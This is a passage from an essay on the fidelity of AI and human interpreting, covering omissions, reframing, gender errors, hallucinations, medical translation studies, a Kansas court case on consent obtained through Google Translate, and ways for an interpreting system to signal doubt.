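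Interpreters who didn't know the subject left out the most. Mapson (2017), in *Book Review*, also reports that only one of the four deaf people Napier consulted thought strategic omissions were appropriate. Napier linked their unease to trust. A deaf student who knows her interpreter is skipping things can't tell which omissions are strategic and which are mistakes.

Strategic omissions can be harmless. For *Interpreting and knowledge mediation in the healthcare setting*, Major and Napier had ten Auslan interpreters take turns interpreting the same simulated appointment between a real doctor and a deaf patient. They compared 412 stretches of interpreting with what the doctor had said and judged that 81 contained less than the original. Twenty of these reductions looked strategic, for instance because the context already made the information clear. Another 34 lost some minor content, and 12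 lost or altered the core message.

The patient said that all ten interpreters had performed adequately, but she couldn't compare the signing with the doctor's speech, and by the later appointments she knew the scenario well. Beyond the twelve failures in 412, some smaller losses also mattered. The doctor said that if the patient's vitamin D was low, "probably what we would do is get you to take a tablet". One interpreter signed that they would have to give her tablets, which turned a likely suggestion into an instruction.

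### How much live AI translation leaves out

Tests of live AI translation often count omissions together with other errors. Sperber and colleagues cite a 2024 system that matched human interpreters on "valid information proportion", a measure of how much of the speaker's information gets through. Its developer, ByteDance, reported in *Seed LiveInterpret 2.0* (2025) that human interpreters judged a later version more than 70% correct in complex situations, with a delay of about three seconds.

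That left up to 30% wrong or missing, and the overall figure doesn't show how much was missing. The difference matters because a doctor may query a garbled sentence but has no reason to query a fluent one that lacks "I think". ByteDance's model is also more than a year old, so its score is a poor guide to the error rates of systems now on sale.

### Telling condensation from omission

Three questions help to separate condensation from omission:

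1. Can the listener recover the missing item from the rest of the rendering or from the situation?
2. Does the item bear on a decision at hand?
3. Did the mediator signal that something was missing?

Leaving an item out is condensation if the listener can recover it or if it is not relevant to any decision. Otherwise it is an omission, which is marked if the mediator signals it and silent if not. The table applies the questions to five things a patient might say, assuming that the mediator gives no signal.

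| Source | Recoverable? | Bears on a decision? | Result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition:** "On Tuesday, yes, Tuesday." | Yes | Perhaps | Condensation |
| **Hesitation:** "I drink, um... two glasses a week." | No | Yes, if the doctor is judging how much she drinks | Silent omission |
| **Small talk:** "Awful rain again." | No | No | Condensation |
| **Aside to her daughter:** "Don't tell him about the fall." | No | Yes | Silent omission |
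| **Muttered qualification:** "I took one this morning, I think." | No | Yes, if he is about to give her another dose | Silent omission |

Even repetition and small talk can be hard to cut safely in a live conversation. If a patient says "No, no, no, I don't want the operation," translating only one "no" would make her refusal sound weaker. Small talk about her walk from the bus stop becomes evidence about her health if she adds that it left her out of breath. A mediator that starts translating before she finishes can't predict which remarks will matter, so in a medical appointment it should translate small talk too, as healthcare interpreters do.

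The aside is hard because the patient didn't mean the doctor to hear it. NCIHC's draft guidance would have the interpreter convey it anyway, which is fair if the interpreter has warned everyone beforehand that everything they say will be interpreted. An earbud often gives no such warning, and in that case a reasonable compromise is to tell the doctor that the patient is speaking to her daughter, without translating the words. He then knows he has missed something and can ask about it. The patient should also get a warning, since an earbud may translate her next aside in full.

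An interpreter should always keep "I think", because it takes almost no time to say and can prevent a double dose. Replacing a list with a general term saves more time but can be dangerous. Sperber and colleagues describe an interpreter who shortens "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" to "electrical appliances", which would be fine in most speeches about household goods. But if a patient says that she takes aspirin, ibuprofen and warfarin, shortening the list to "some tablets" would conceal a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

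The test's weakness is that the mediator has to know what the listener is deciding. A doctor may be considering possibilities he hasn't mentioned. When the mediator can't tell whether something bears on a decision, it should assume it does.

### Hesitations and false starts

Speech products commonly remove hesitations, repeated words and abandoned phrases. DeepL filters them out of live translations, along with short affirmations such as "uh-huh", because they clutter the text. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used transcription model, also tends to leave out "um" and "uh". This makes sense in a business meeting, where most people only want to know what their colleagues decided.

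In a clinic, "uh-huh" may be a patient's whole answer to a question about chest pain. Tran and colleagues (2023), in *'Mm-hm,' 'Uh-uh'*, tested two commercial speech recognition services on recorded medical appointments, and both got nearly all sounds like this wrong when they carried clinical information. Hesitations can also be evidence, because sudden difficulty finding words may be a sign of a stroke, which a doctor could miss if given only fluent English.

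False starts can reveal something the speaker decided not to say. A doctor asks a patient how she got her bruises, and she answers, *Mi marido... me caí por las escaleras* ("My husband... I fell down the stairs"). A program that tidies her speech would deliver only "I fell down the stairs." The abandoned words give the doctor a reason to speak to her alone, though they don't prove that her husband hurt her. A lawyer would want a jury to hear them too, and the court codes require interpreters to include them.

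If a system keeps every hesitation, its captions may be hard to follow, and a person who stutters may not want a synthetic voice to repeat every syllable. It would be reasonable to let speakers choose to have their own stutter edited out, provided that the listener knows. For everyone else in a clinic or court, the system should keep hesitations by default.

Because translation is delayed, the doctor also can't tell whether four seconds of silence in the earbud mean that the patient is hesitating or that the system is waiting for a verb. If the system displayed a note on his phone when she paused before answering, he would be able to tell the difference.

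### Verbatim and edited captions

Television broadcasters and deaf viewers have argued for decades about whether captions should reproduce every word. Broadcasters who favour editing say that people often talk faster than viewers can comfortably read, and that viewers need time to look at the picture. In live programmes, a human captioner who tries to keep every word may fall behind or make more mistakes.

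Many deaf viewers and their organisations want verbatim captions because hearing viewers get every word, and object to an editor deciding what deaf viewers need. Editing also creates a mismatch that people who lip-read or have some hearing can notice. If they see a politician say "perhaps" and the caption omits it, they have good reason to wonder what else is missing.

Research on reading speed partly supports each side. For *Viewer Reaction to Different Television Captioning Speeds* (1998), Carl Jensema showed short captioned videos to 578 people. They found about 145 words a minute most comfortable, but most had little trouble until the speed reached at least 170. In *Parameters in Television Captioning for Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Adults* (2008), Burnham and colleagues varied caption speed and the amount of editing separately. The effects depended heavily on how well people read, so no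 single level of editing would suit every deaf viewer.

AI captions weaken the broadcasters' case for condensing. Speech recognition can keep up with a fast talker, so it doesn't need to paraphrase to save time. Reading speed still matters, but people reading captions on a phone can scroll back, which live television viewers usually can't do. Live captions should therefore be verbatim by default, with a condensed version for readers who ask for one. The American relay rule already requires this for telephone calls, which are relayed verbatim unless the user requests a summary. Readers who choose the condensed version should still be able to open the full text, because they may later find that they need a word that was cut.

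## Reframing: changed names, viewpoint and emphasis

A rendering can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a patient says in Spanish, "The tablets made me faint, so I stopped taking them. I told your colleague, but he ignored me." The doctor's app summarises this as "The patient has stopped taking her tablets. She has been fainting. She is unhappy with a colleague." Together, these sentences suggest that she fainted because she stopped the tablets, so the doctor may tell her to start again. The summary also replaces her complaint that the colleague ignored her with a description of her mood.

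This is reframing, which changes the name, viewpoint or emphasis but not the events. An auditor who checked the summary one sentence at a time would pass it, because it would mislead the doctor only when read as a whole.

### Two altered broadcasts

In February 2025, NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, shut down an AI subtitling service because of a name. The service turned the English audio of NHK's international channel into English subtitles, then used Google's software to translate them into other languages in real time, according to Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

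On February 10, the channel's report on China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims under the name Diaoyu. An NHK employee noticed that some Chinese subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands", according to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). NHK ended the subtitle service in all nine languages that day. It also found similar mistakes from the previous four days, according to Yahoo News Japan's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025). NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, called the translations unstable and said NHK urgently needed an AI translation system of its own.

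Probably nobody intended the change. Most Chinese texts call the islands Diaoyu, so a system trained on them would tend to produce that name whatever the speaker had said. The subtitles identified the right islands and kept the Japanese position that they belong to Okinawa, but they made Japan's public broadcaster appear to use China's name.

NHK had a recent reason to be sensitive about this. In August 2024, a newscaster on its Chinese-language radio news departed from his script to say that the islands were Chinese territory. Inaba apologised to the ruling party (The Japan Times, 2024), and a court later ordered the newscaster to pay NHK ¥11 million (The Japan Times).

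A human interpreter made a more serious change in August 2012, when Egypt's president, Mohamed Morsi, spoke at a summit in Tehran. When Morsi criticised the government of Syria, an ally of Iran, the interpreter on Iranian state television said "Bahrain" instead of "Syria". Morsi therefore seemed to be attacking a government that Iran itself had criticised for its treatment of Shiite protesters (Los Angeles Times, *Egypt president criticized Syria; Iranian viewers hear ‘Bahrain’*, 2012). The interpreter also changed "Arab Spring" to "Islamist Awakening", according to Egypt Independent.

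Replacing Syria with Bahrain goes beyond reframing because it makes Morsi accuse a different government. The phrase "Islamist Awakening" is reframing in the strict sense, since it refers to the same uprisings but presents them as religious, as Iran's leaders preferred to see them.

Amwal Al Ghad's *Iran Acknowledges Translation Error In Morsi Speech* reported that Ezzatollah Zarghami, the head of Iran's state broadcaster, said a translator had made a single mistake on one channel. But Egypt Independent reported that the interpreter replaced every mention of Syria. If so, a slip of the tongue is unlikely, especially as both changes suited the government. It is still unclear whether anyone ordered them, because the interpreter may have been afraid to repeat criticism of an ally on live television.

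Whatever the intent, Chinese readers had no reason to suspect that NHK had used another name, nor did Iranian viewers have reason to suspect that Morsi had criticised Syria. NHK warned viewers that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, but neither that notice nor Apple's footnote about AirPods indicated that this kind of change was possible.

### Contested names

A mediator can usually keep the name the speaker chose. When an NHK newsreader says "Senkaku", a Chinese subtitle could use 尖阁诸岛, the Chinese written form of the Japanese name. If a Chinese official says "Diaoyu" in the same report, the subtitle should keep that too. Where readers may not recognise a name, the system could add the other name in brackets, much as interpreters openly add notes.

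A glossary, which specifies translations for particular terms, would probably have prevented NHK's error. But a crude glossary that replaced both names with "Senkaku" could cause the opposite error, making a Chinese official appear to accept Japan's name for the islands.

Broadcasters also control names through their scripts. Hu, the newscaster whom NHK dismissed, told the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan that NHK's scripts had once given both names for the islands but later dropped the Chinese one. He also said that NHK used "Nanjing incident" for what Chinese speakers call the Nanjing massacre. Hu was in a dispute with NHK, so his account may be one-sided. A broadcaster is entitled to choose the vocabulary of its own reports, where it is the speaker, but not the words of people it quotes.

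Names for groups of people are harder to translate, because a literal equivalent can carry a different attitude. Many Roma in Spain call themselves *gitanos*, but many Roma elsewhere find the English word "Gypsy" offensive. If a patient says *Soy gitana* as a neutral description of herself, "I'm Roma" is probably a better translation than "I'm a Gypsy". If somebody shouts *gitana* at her as an insult, translating it as "Roma" would hide the hostility.

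### Political vocabulary

Political terms for the same facts often express different viewpoints. A patient might say that her husband is *sin papeles* ("without papers"), meaning that he has no legal permission to live in the country. Translating this as "undocumented" keeps her viewpoint, while "an illegal immigrant" describes the same legal status but makes her sound as if she disapproves of him.

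Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, tested how language models handle a loaded word whose meaning depends on who is speaking. They gave eight models recipes in English and asked for translations into the language of an unnamed "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". They wrote the requests in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses.

The safest response would have been to ask which language the user meant. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked most often, but the models generally picked a language, and when they didn't stay in English, they most often chose Russian. All eight models answered some requests written in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian or Azerbaijani with Russian, and some in Hebrew with Arabic. Few people would phrase a real request this way, and the researchers used another model to classify the responses. But speakers do say things like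 "the enemy" without naming anyone, and an interpreter should keep the phrase as vague as it was, without supplying a country.

Gorovaia and colleagues summarise two studies that provide more direct evidence. Levit and colleagues (2025) found that translations from Hebrew into English leaned left and translations from English into Hebrew leaned right, though not consistently across models. Smirnov (2026) found that a translation could make a controversial civil-society document seem legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the source was in Russian or Ukrainian. If live systems behave similarly, an Israeli and an American could each get a false idea of the other's politics.

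### Gender that the source does not give

When a doctor says "I'm not convinced" in English, the obvious Spanish translation specifies the doctor's gender, which the English doesn't. It is *No estoy convencida* for a woman and *No estoy convencido* for a man.

*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) tested how three systems translated sentences like this from recorded English speech into Spanish, French and Italian. The researchers knew which pronouns the speakers used for themselves. The table shows how often each system chose the right gender when it produced one of the expected words.

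| System | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|
| **SeamlessM4T** | 14% | 90% |
| **ZeroSwot** | 51% | 75% |
| **Older encoder-decoder model** | 79% | 92% |

SeamlessM4T used masculine forms for nearly every woman speaker. Like ZeroSwot, it connects a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which discards much of the information about the voice. An older model keeps that information. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found that this model strongly favoured masculine forms when the researchers removed the audio, but could override that preference when it had the speaker's voice.

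The older model also translated worst of the three overall, so a hospital comparing only general quality scores would have chosen a system that misgendered more women. Current automatic scores would not have revealed the problem. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested scoring programs on pairs of translations that differed in the speaker's gender. The best existing program scored the correct one higher only 55% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

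Text models also tend to choose masculine forms. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), two models did so about 85% of the time when nothing in the source indicated a person's gender. A version of one of them that was trained to follow instructions chose feminine forms more often, about 25% of the time. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested translation into English from six languages whose pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she", including Turkish and Finnish. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones. Both studies used models that are now old.

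A system that hears the speaker may still rely on stereotypes. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested five speech models on 180 recordings in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Male and female voices read first-person passages on topics that people associate with men, women or neither. Asked for the speaker's gender, OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio was wrong 2% of the time when the topic matched the voice and about 90% of the time when it didn't. In English, it identified every man who talked about a stereotypically feminine topic as a woman.

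The models made the same mistake in summaries, which refer to the speaker in the third person. When they translated Spanish or Mandarin into English and kept the speaker's "I", they added no gendered pronouns. Speaking as "I", as interpreters do, therefore has another advantage, but it doesn't solve the problem in languages like Spanish, where "I" sentences can also reveal gender.

### Questions that become statements

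Suppose a surgeon asks a Spanish-speaking patient, "You want the operation?", and only his rising pitch marks it as a question. In Spanish, *Usted quiere la operación* can also be a question or a statement, so the synthetic voice has to convey the difference through intonation. If the system misses the rise, the patient may hear a statement. She may think the decision has been made and nod politely, and the surgeon may take her nod for consent.

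*Speech is More Than Words* (2024) tests whether speech translators use intonation, stress and pauses. The researchers generated pairs of recordings with the same English words delivered differently, and compared the translations into German, Spanish and Japanese. The systems often registered the difference internally but still produced the same translation. Direct models did better than cascades. A cascade can still translate a question correctly if the speech recogniser writes a question mark, so developers should check the punctuation in transcripts as well as the words.

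Changing a statement into a question can also mislead the listener. If a patient says "I can go home" and the doctor hears "Can I go home?", he will think she is waiting for his permission when she has already decided to leave.

### Which point comes first

The order of true statements can change how people interpret them. In an experiment published in 1946, the psychologist Solomon Asch described a person to students with a list of adjectives that ran from "intelligent" and "industrious" to "stubborn" and "envious". Students who heard the good qualities first formed a better impression than students who heard the same list in reverse.

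An interpreter who works sentence by sentence mostly keeps the speaker's order, but a summariser chooses a new one. If a patient spends most of an appointment describing how a doctor ignored her and mentions at the end that she has missed some tablets, a summary might open with "Patient is not taking medication as prescribed." That may be the most useful fact for the next doctor, but putting it first makes her complaint look like an excuse.

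Grouping points by topic is a normal part of summarising, and the listener knows that a summary does not follow the speaker's order. A fair compromise would let the summary reorder her points but say which one she raised first, and keep each cause with its effect. "She stopped the tablets because they made her faint" is hardly longer than two separate sentences, and it would have prevented the doctor's misunderstanding at the start of this section.

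### Whether any wording is neutral

The translation scholar Mona Baker would object that no wording available to a mediator is neutral. In *Translation and Conflict* (2006), she argues that people make sense of events through narratives, and that translators help to spread or challenge those narratives whether they mean to or not. One way they do this is through the labels they choose. "The West Bank" and "Judea and Samaria" refer to roughly the same land, but belong to different narratives about who has a right to it.

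Fidelity requires an interpreter to keep the speaker's label, even though Baker is right that neither "Judea and Samaria" nor "the West Bank" is neutral. If an Israeli settler says "Judea and Samaria", a Palestinian listener learns something about him that "the West Bank" would conceal. Repeating the phrase does help to circulate it, and Baker thinks translators may sometimes have to refuse a job for such reasons. A refusal is at least open, whereas an interpreter who silently corrected the settler's vocabulary would make him seem more moderate than he is.

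This answer doesn't work when there is no speaker. An app that describes a street to a blind user may have to call a crowd either "protesters" or "rioters". It can reduce the problem by reporting what the camera shows, such as "about fifty people with placards, one of whom has thrown a bottle", and leaving the label to the user.

It also fails when the target language forces a choice the speaker never made. The mediator can often find a natural phrase that avoids the choice. For example, *No me convence* ("It doesn't convince me") conveys the doctor's doubt without revealing her gender. *ProText* (2026) includes examples of models doing something similar in English summaries, such as keeping "partner" for someone whose gender the source didn't mention.

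Avoiding a choice between "he" and "she" can make a translation awkward. Zahraei and Emami trained a small model to use "one" where a Turkish or Finnish pronoun could mean either. It scored 87.6% on their full test, compared with 35.4% for GPT-4, though the comparison favours a model trained to give the expected answer. Its general translation quality fell slightly, and it produced sentences like "One is helpful and kind." Singular "they" would sound more natural, but Zahraei and Emami avoided it because listeners might think it meant several people.

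If no natural phrase is available, the speaker should decide. The doctor could tell the app once, before the appointment, which forms to use for her. Guessing from her voice would be right more often than always using the masculine, but it would repeatedly misgender people whose voices aren't typical of their gender. Fucci and colleagues also warn against making such guesses the default.

A setting can't supply the gender of people the speaker merely mentions. If the doctor says "My cousin had the same operation", the Spanish translation has to use *primo* (male) or *prima* (female). A human interpreter could ask which, if it mattered. An AI interpreter could choose one and display "gender not stated" on the patient's phone. This would keep her from mistaking the guess for something the doctor had said, without delaying the conversation.

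## Mistakes, inventions and the duty to signal doubt

A patient who sees "gender not stated" on her phone knows that the system has guessed. Interpreting systems guess far more often about what a speaker said, usually without any sign that they have done so. If noise blurs the difference between *dos semanas* (two weeks) and *doce semanas* (twelve weeks), the system has to pick one, and the doctor hears it in the same voice as everything else.

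A wrong choice made despite reasonable care is an honest error, but a mediator who can make mistakes must do more to be honest than avoid deliberate deception. Someone who states a thing flatly implies that she has good grounds for it, so an interpreter who half heard a number and repeats it firmly overstates her grounds, even if the number is right. She should show her doubt, correct herself when she learns she was wrong, and tell people beforehand what she can't do well.

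With an AI system, these duties fall on the developer and the deployer. They can't predict which sentences the system will get wrong. But if their tests show that it gets a third of its Burmese translations wrong, and they let it speak Burmese as confidently as Spanish, they know that listeners will trust it too much. Letting it sound that confident is dishonest, even though each error may be an honest mistake.

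The doctor needs to know which sentence to doubt. Knowing that machines make mistakes isn't enough, because if he distrusts every sentence equally, he will waste time on good translations and check the bad one no harder than the rest.

### How often human interpreters err

Human interpreters make a lot of mistakes. In 2003 the paediatrician Glenn Flores and his colleagues analysed 13 taped visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's clinic. They counted 396 errors, about 31 a visit, and judged that 63% could have affected the child's care. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an antibiotic that children swallow, into both of her child's ears. Of the errors made by hospital interpreters, 53% could have affected care, compared with 77% of those made by untrained interpreters, such as relatives and passing staff.

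Flores, Abreu and colleagues (2012), in *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences*, repeated the exercise with 57 visits to two children's emergency departments. They found 1,884 errors, or about 33 a visit, and judged that 18% of them, about six a visit, could have had clinical consequences. That share was 12% with professional interpreters, 22% with untrained ones and 20% with no interpreter.

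Training made the largest difference. Professional interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors could have had consequences. Those with less training made a median of 33 errors per visit, and 12% of their errors could have had consequences. Years of experience had no significant effect.

*The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a later study of emergency departments, rated about half of all errors as important. It attributes the gap between Flores' two results to differences in who the untrained interpreters were. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share of errors rated important also fell for professionals, from 53% to 12%. The raters may have applied a different threshold. The comparison between groups within one study is more reliable than any single percentage. It suggests that a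 hospital should compare an app with whoever would otherwise interpret, since an app that is worse than a well-trained professional may still be better than an untrained relative.

### Words from silence

Speech recognition programs sometimes produce words during silences, which a human interpreter would not do. The best-known example is OpenAI's Whisper. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained material with no basis in the recording, and roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. Inventions were more common in recordings with long pauses, so a patient who hesitates because she is ill or frightened is more likely to have a transcript that includes things she didn't say.

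*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on recordings that contained no speech. One version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. Developers can prevent some of this by detecting silence and not sending it to the recogniser.

Newer speech recognisers hallucinate far less in good conditions. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that six existing models hallucinated in at most 0.014% of English test samples. When speakers mixed languages, as many bilingual patients do, the rate rose to between 0.3% and 1.8%.

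Noise makes a bigger difference. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026), two speech models rarely invented anything when transcribing VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, but did so in up to 20% of samples from noisier phone calls. The researchers used automatic scores to help identify inventions, so some of the 20% may be very bad mishearings instead. Either way, a hospital can't rely on a score from clean recordings to predict how well a system will work on a ward.

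### The Alibaba figure

*Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation*, an article in the trade publication Slator, reported much more alarming hallucination rates for translation, from 33% to nearly 60% across 17 language models. These rates are real, but they don't mean that the models invented something in every second or third sentence.

In *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues set out to collect sentences that models find hard. They had four models translate about 4 million English sentences, each into one of 11 languages, which gave 16 million translations. Three other models looked for hallucinations. Professional linguists checked every case that at least two of the three had flagged and confirmed 5,435 failures, or about one in 3,000 translations.

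Wu and colleagues then gave the sentences behind those failures to 17 models. Because at least one model had already failed on each sentence, the published failure rates are probably higher than they would be on a general sample. A small ByteDance model did far worse than the rest, failing 84% of the time. On older collections of test sentences, leading models had a failure rate of 0%.

The count also includes failures that a listener would notice at once, such as output in Chinese when the user asked for Japanese. About two-thirds of GPT-4o-mini's failures in the original collection were outputs in the wrong language. But 69% of the failures by Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max were added facts, which are much harder to spot. When one model translated "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" into Chinese, it added that the speaker had bought the box on Tmall, an Alibaba shopping site.

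These were all text models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The effect of length is more relevant to conversation, because people often speak in short phrases. In the full collection, failures were most common in texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24%.

### Tests in medicine

Researchers first tested machine translation in hospitals on discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home. In a 2021 study by Taira and colleagues, Google Translate preserved the meaning of 94% of the instructions in Spanish but only 55% in Armenian.

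AI translation still makes more errors in some languages than in others. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, professional translators scored AI and professional translations without knowing which was which. In Spanish, 7% of sections had errors that could affect care, whether AI or a professional had translated them. In Chinese, the figures were 52% for AI and 20% for professionals, and in Somali they were 92% and 13%.

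A study by Kong and colleagues seems to contradict the Chinese result. *Beyond translation*, a review, reports that in the study GPT-4 and Google Translate both got more than 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. But if a program gets 93% of sentences right and its errors fall at random, a section of ten sentences has a 52% chance of containing at least one error. Buyers should therefore ask whether an accuracy figure is for sentences or whole sections.

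*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested speech translation on 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients, with the "ums" left in. Early in 2026, an investigator read each passage aloud to Google Translate, while human interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators translated all the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know the language or source of each translation judged which errors were clinically significant. The table shows how many of the 14 passages had such an error.

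| Language | Google Translate | Human interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 2 | 0 |
| **Vietnamese** | 2 | 1 |
| **Amharic** | 4 | 3 |
| **Arabic** | 5 | 0 |
| **Swahili** | 7 | 0 |
| **Burmese** | 8 | 0 |
| **All six** | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

In one passage, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning." A patient who heard that could easily skip a medicine she was supposed to take daily.

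The sample is small, and the translators may have introduced some of the errors when they turned the passages back into English. The passages averaged 78.5 words, so one error in three passages is a lower rate than it sounds. The test predates Google's current live model. Still, the interpreters had taken only short courses and held no national certification, so the test didn't compare the app with the best interpreters available.

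Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result from Houston in *Evaluating LingualAI*, which compared their university's own interpreting app with certified interpreters. Actors performed scripted appointments in English and Spanish, and nine bilingual clinicians rated the translated audio from 1 to 5 without being told its source. The app scored 4.70 for meaning, close to the interpreters' 4.82, but only 3.72 for fluency of speech, against their 4.86. The clinicians also had less confidence in using the app with patients.

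The app's stilted voice may have made clinicians trust it less than its accuracy warranted. That mistake is much less harmful than trusting a system too much, which becomes more likely as synthetic voices improve, because a developer can make a system sound warm and natural without making its translations more accurate.

### A search on a Kansas highway

At about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed his questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered aloud. The US District Court for the District of Kansas described what followed in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018).

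Wolting gave Cruz-Zamora a warning for the registration, said "Adios", and then asked if he could ask him a few more questions. He learned that Cruz-Zamora was carrying $7,700 in cash and asked to search the car. Cruz-Zamora seemed to agree, and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

At the hearing, Wolting said he had typed either "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" Google Translate translated the first as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* The verb *buscar* usually means "to look for", so Cruz-Zamora may have thought Wolting was asking to look for the car, even though they were sitting next to it. Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car."

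Wolting had also pointed to his eyes and then at the car. Cruz-Zamora answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah… yeah. Go. Yes." Moments earlier he had told Wolting that he didn't understand, and an interpreter who reviewed the video counted nine times he said this during the stop. The patrol car's camera recorded his answers, but nobody had a record of the typed questions or their translations, so the court could not tell which question he was saying yes to.

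The government had to prove that Cruz-Zamora's consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and the court ruled that it had not. The government also argued that Wolting had relied on the app in good faith, and cited a Texas case, *Salas Antuna*, in which a court had accepted nearly the same Spanish words. But the officer in Texas had first asked in English and the driver had responded by opening the trunk, while Cruz-Zamora had done nothing that showed he understood.

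Judge Carlos Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to an otherwise illegal search. Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable. The judge suppressed the drugs as evidence.

The court based its decision on Cruz-Zamora's visible confusion and the missing record as well as the translation of one verb. It did not decide whether a better translation, properly recorded, could secure consent. Translation systems have improved since the hearing in May 2018, when an expert witness could say that Google Translate took no account of context.

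### Why fluent errors are worse

Wolting couldn't read the Spanish, so he judged the translations by whether the answers seemed appropriate. That is a weak test, because "yes" is an appropriate answer to almost any request for permission. *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* is also a grammatical question, so Cruz-Zamora could guess its meaning without realising that the software had gone wrong.

A garbled translation can alert the listener to an error, but this only helps if the listener then stops. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, describes a Pennsylvania case in which a state trooper using Google Translate on his phone got an answer that included "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". He could see that something was wrong but carried on, even though he had Spanish consent forms in his car, and the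 courts suppressed what he found.

Users may not notice an error when the output is fluent. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian builder's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him, reportedly before any officer who knew Arabic had read the original.

Two mistakes from the 2021 study of discharge instructions also show that a plausible mistranslation can be more dangerous than an absurd one. In Armenian, Google Translate told a patient to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen, which no patient would do. In Chinese, it turned a warning to stop taking Coumadin, a blood thinner, into a warning to stop taking soybean. A patient could follow that advice for days while still taking a drug that might make her bleed.

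Older translation programs often produced nonsense when they lost track of the source. Language models seldom do, because they are trained to produce likely text and can do so even without information from the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva, 2026) contrasts the older programs' "neurobabble" with additions by language models that can be hard to detect, especially when they are short and fit their surroundings. *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (Lopez Vera, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a patient's idiom for pressure in the chest is translated as "discomfort". The doctor might then delay tests for heart disease.

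Better systems make fewer errors, which may outweigh all this, but a lower error count alone doesn't show that it does. If a system makes 20 errors in an appointment and the doctor notices 15, he leaves with five false beliefs. If its successor makes only six errors but he notices none of them, he leaves with six.

### Ways to signal doubt

Sperber and colleagues summarise the routine conference interpreters follow when they are unsure. If the doubtful detail is minor, the interpreter makes it more general. If it is important, she asks the speaker or, if she can't, admits that she missed it. If this keeps happening, perhaps because the sound is bad, she warns the audience and may stop interpreting until it improves.

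An AI interpreter that couldn't tell *dos semanas* from *doce semanas* could ask the patient, "Did you say two weeks or twelve?" In a conversation, asking is the best remedy because the patient knows the answer. Naming both possibilities works better than "Please repeat that", since she might repeat it just as unclearly. The system should tell the doctor that it is checking something, or he will take the silence for hesitation. In a lecture, where nobody can interrupt, the system could give both readings: "two weeks, or possibly twelve". That takes a second, but it is only practical when the doubt concerns a word or a number.

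A soft tone before a doubtful phrase, or a coloured mark in the transcript, takes even less time. But neither shows the doctor what might be wrong, and he won't see the mark if he is looking at the patient, as he should be. The doctor can't mistake a tone or mark for the patient's own words, though, whereas a spoken doubt needs a label such as "The interpreter is unsure".

Reading back catches errors that the system hasn't noticed. If the app had shown Wolting its Spanish question translated back into English, he would probably have seen "Can I find the car" and rephrased his question. The method can fail, because *buscar* can also mean "search", and a different program might have translated the Spanish back into exactly what he typed. Reading back also doubles the length of whatever it covers, so it suits consent, doses and allergies better than a whole appointment.

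Sometimes a later remark reveals that the system made an error. If it told the doctor "twelve weeks" and the patient then mentions that she took her last tablet on the first of the month, the system should say at once, "Correction from the interpreter: two weeks, not twelve." Court interpreters already have this duty. If the system corrects a caption, a reader who has looked away will miss the change unless it is marked.

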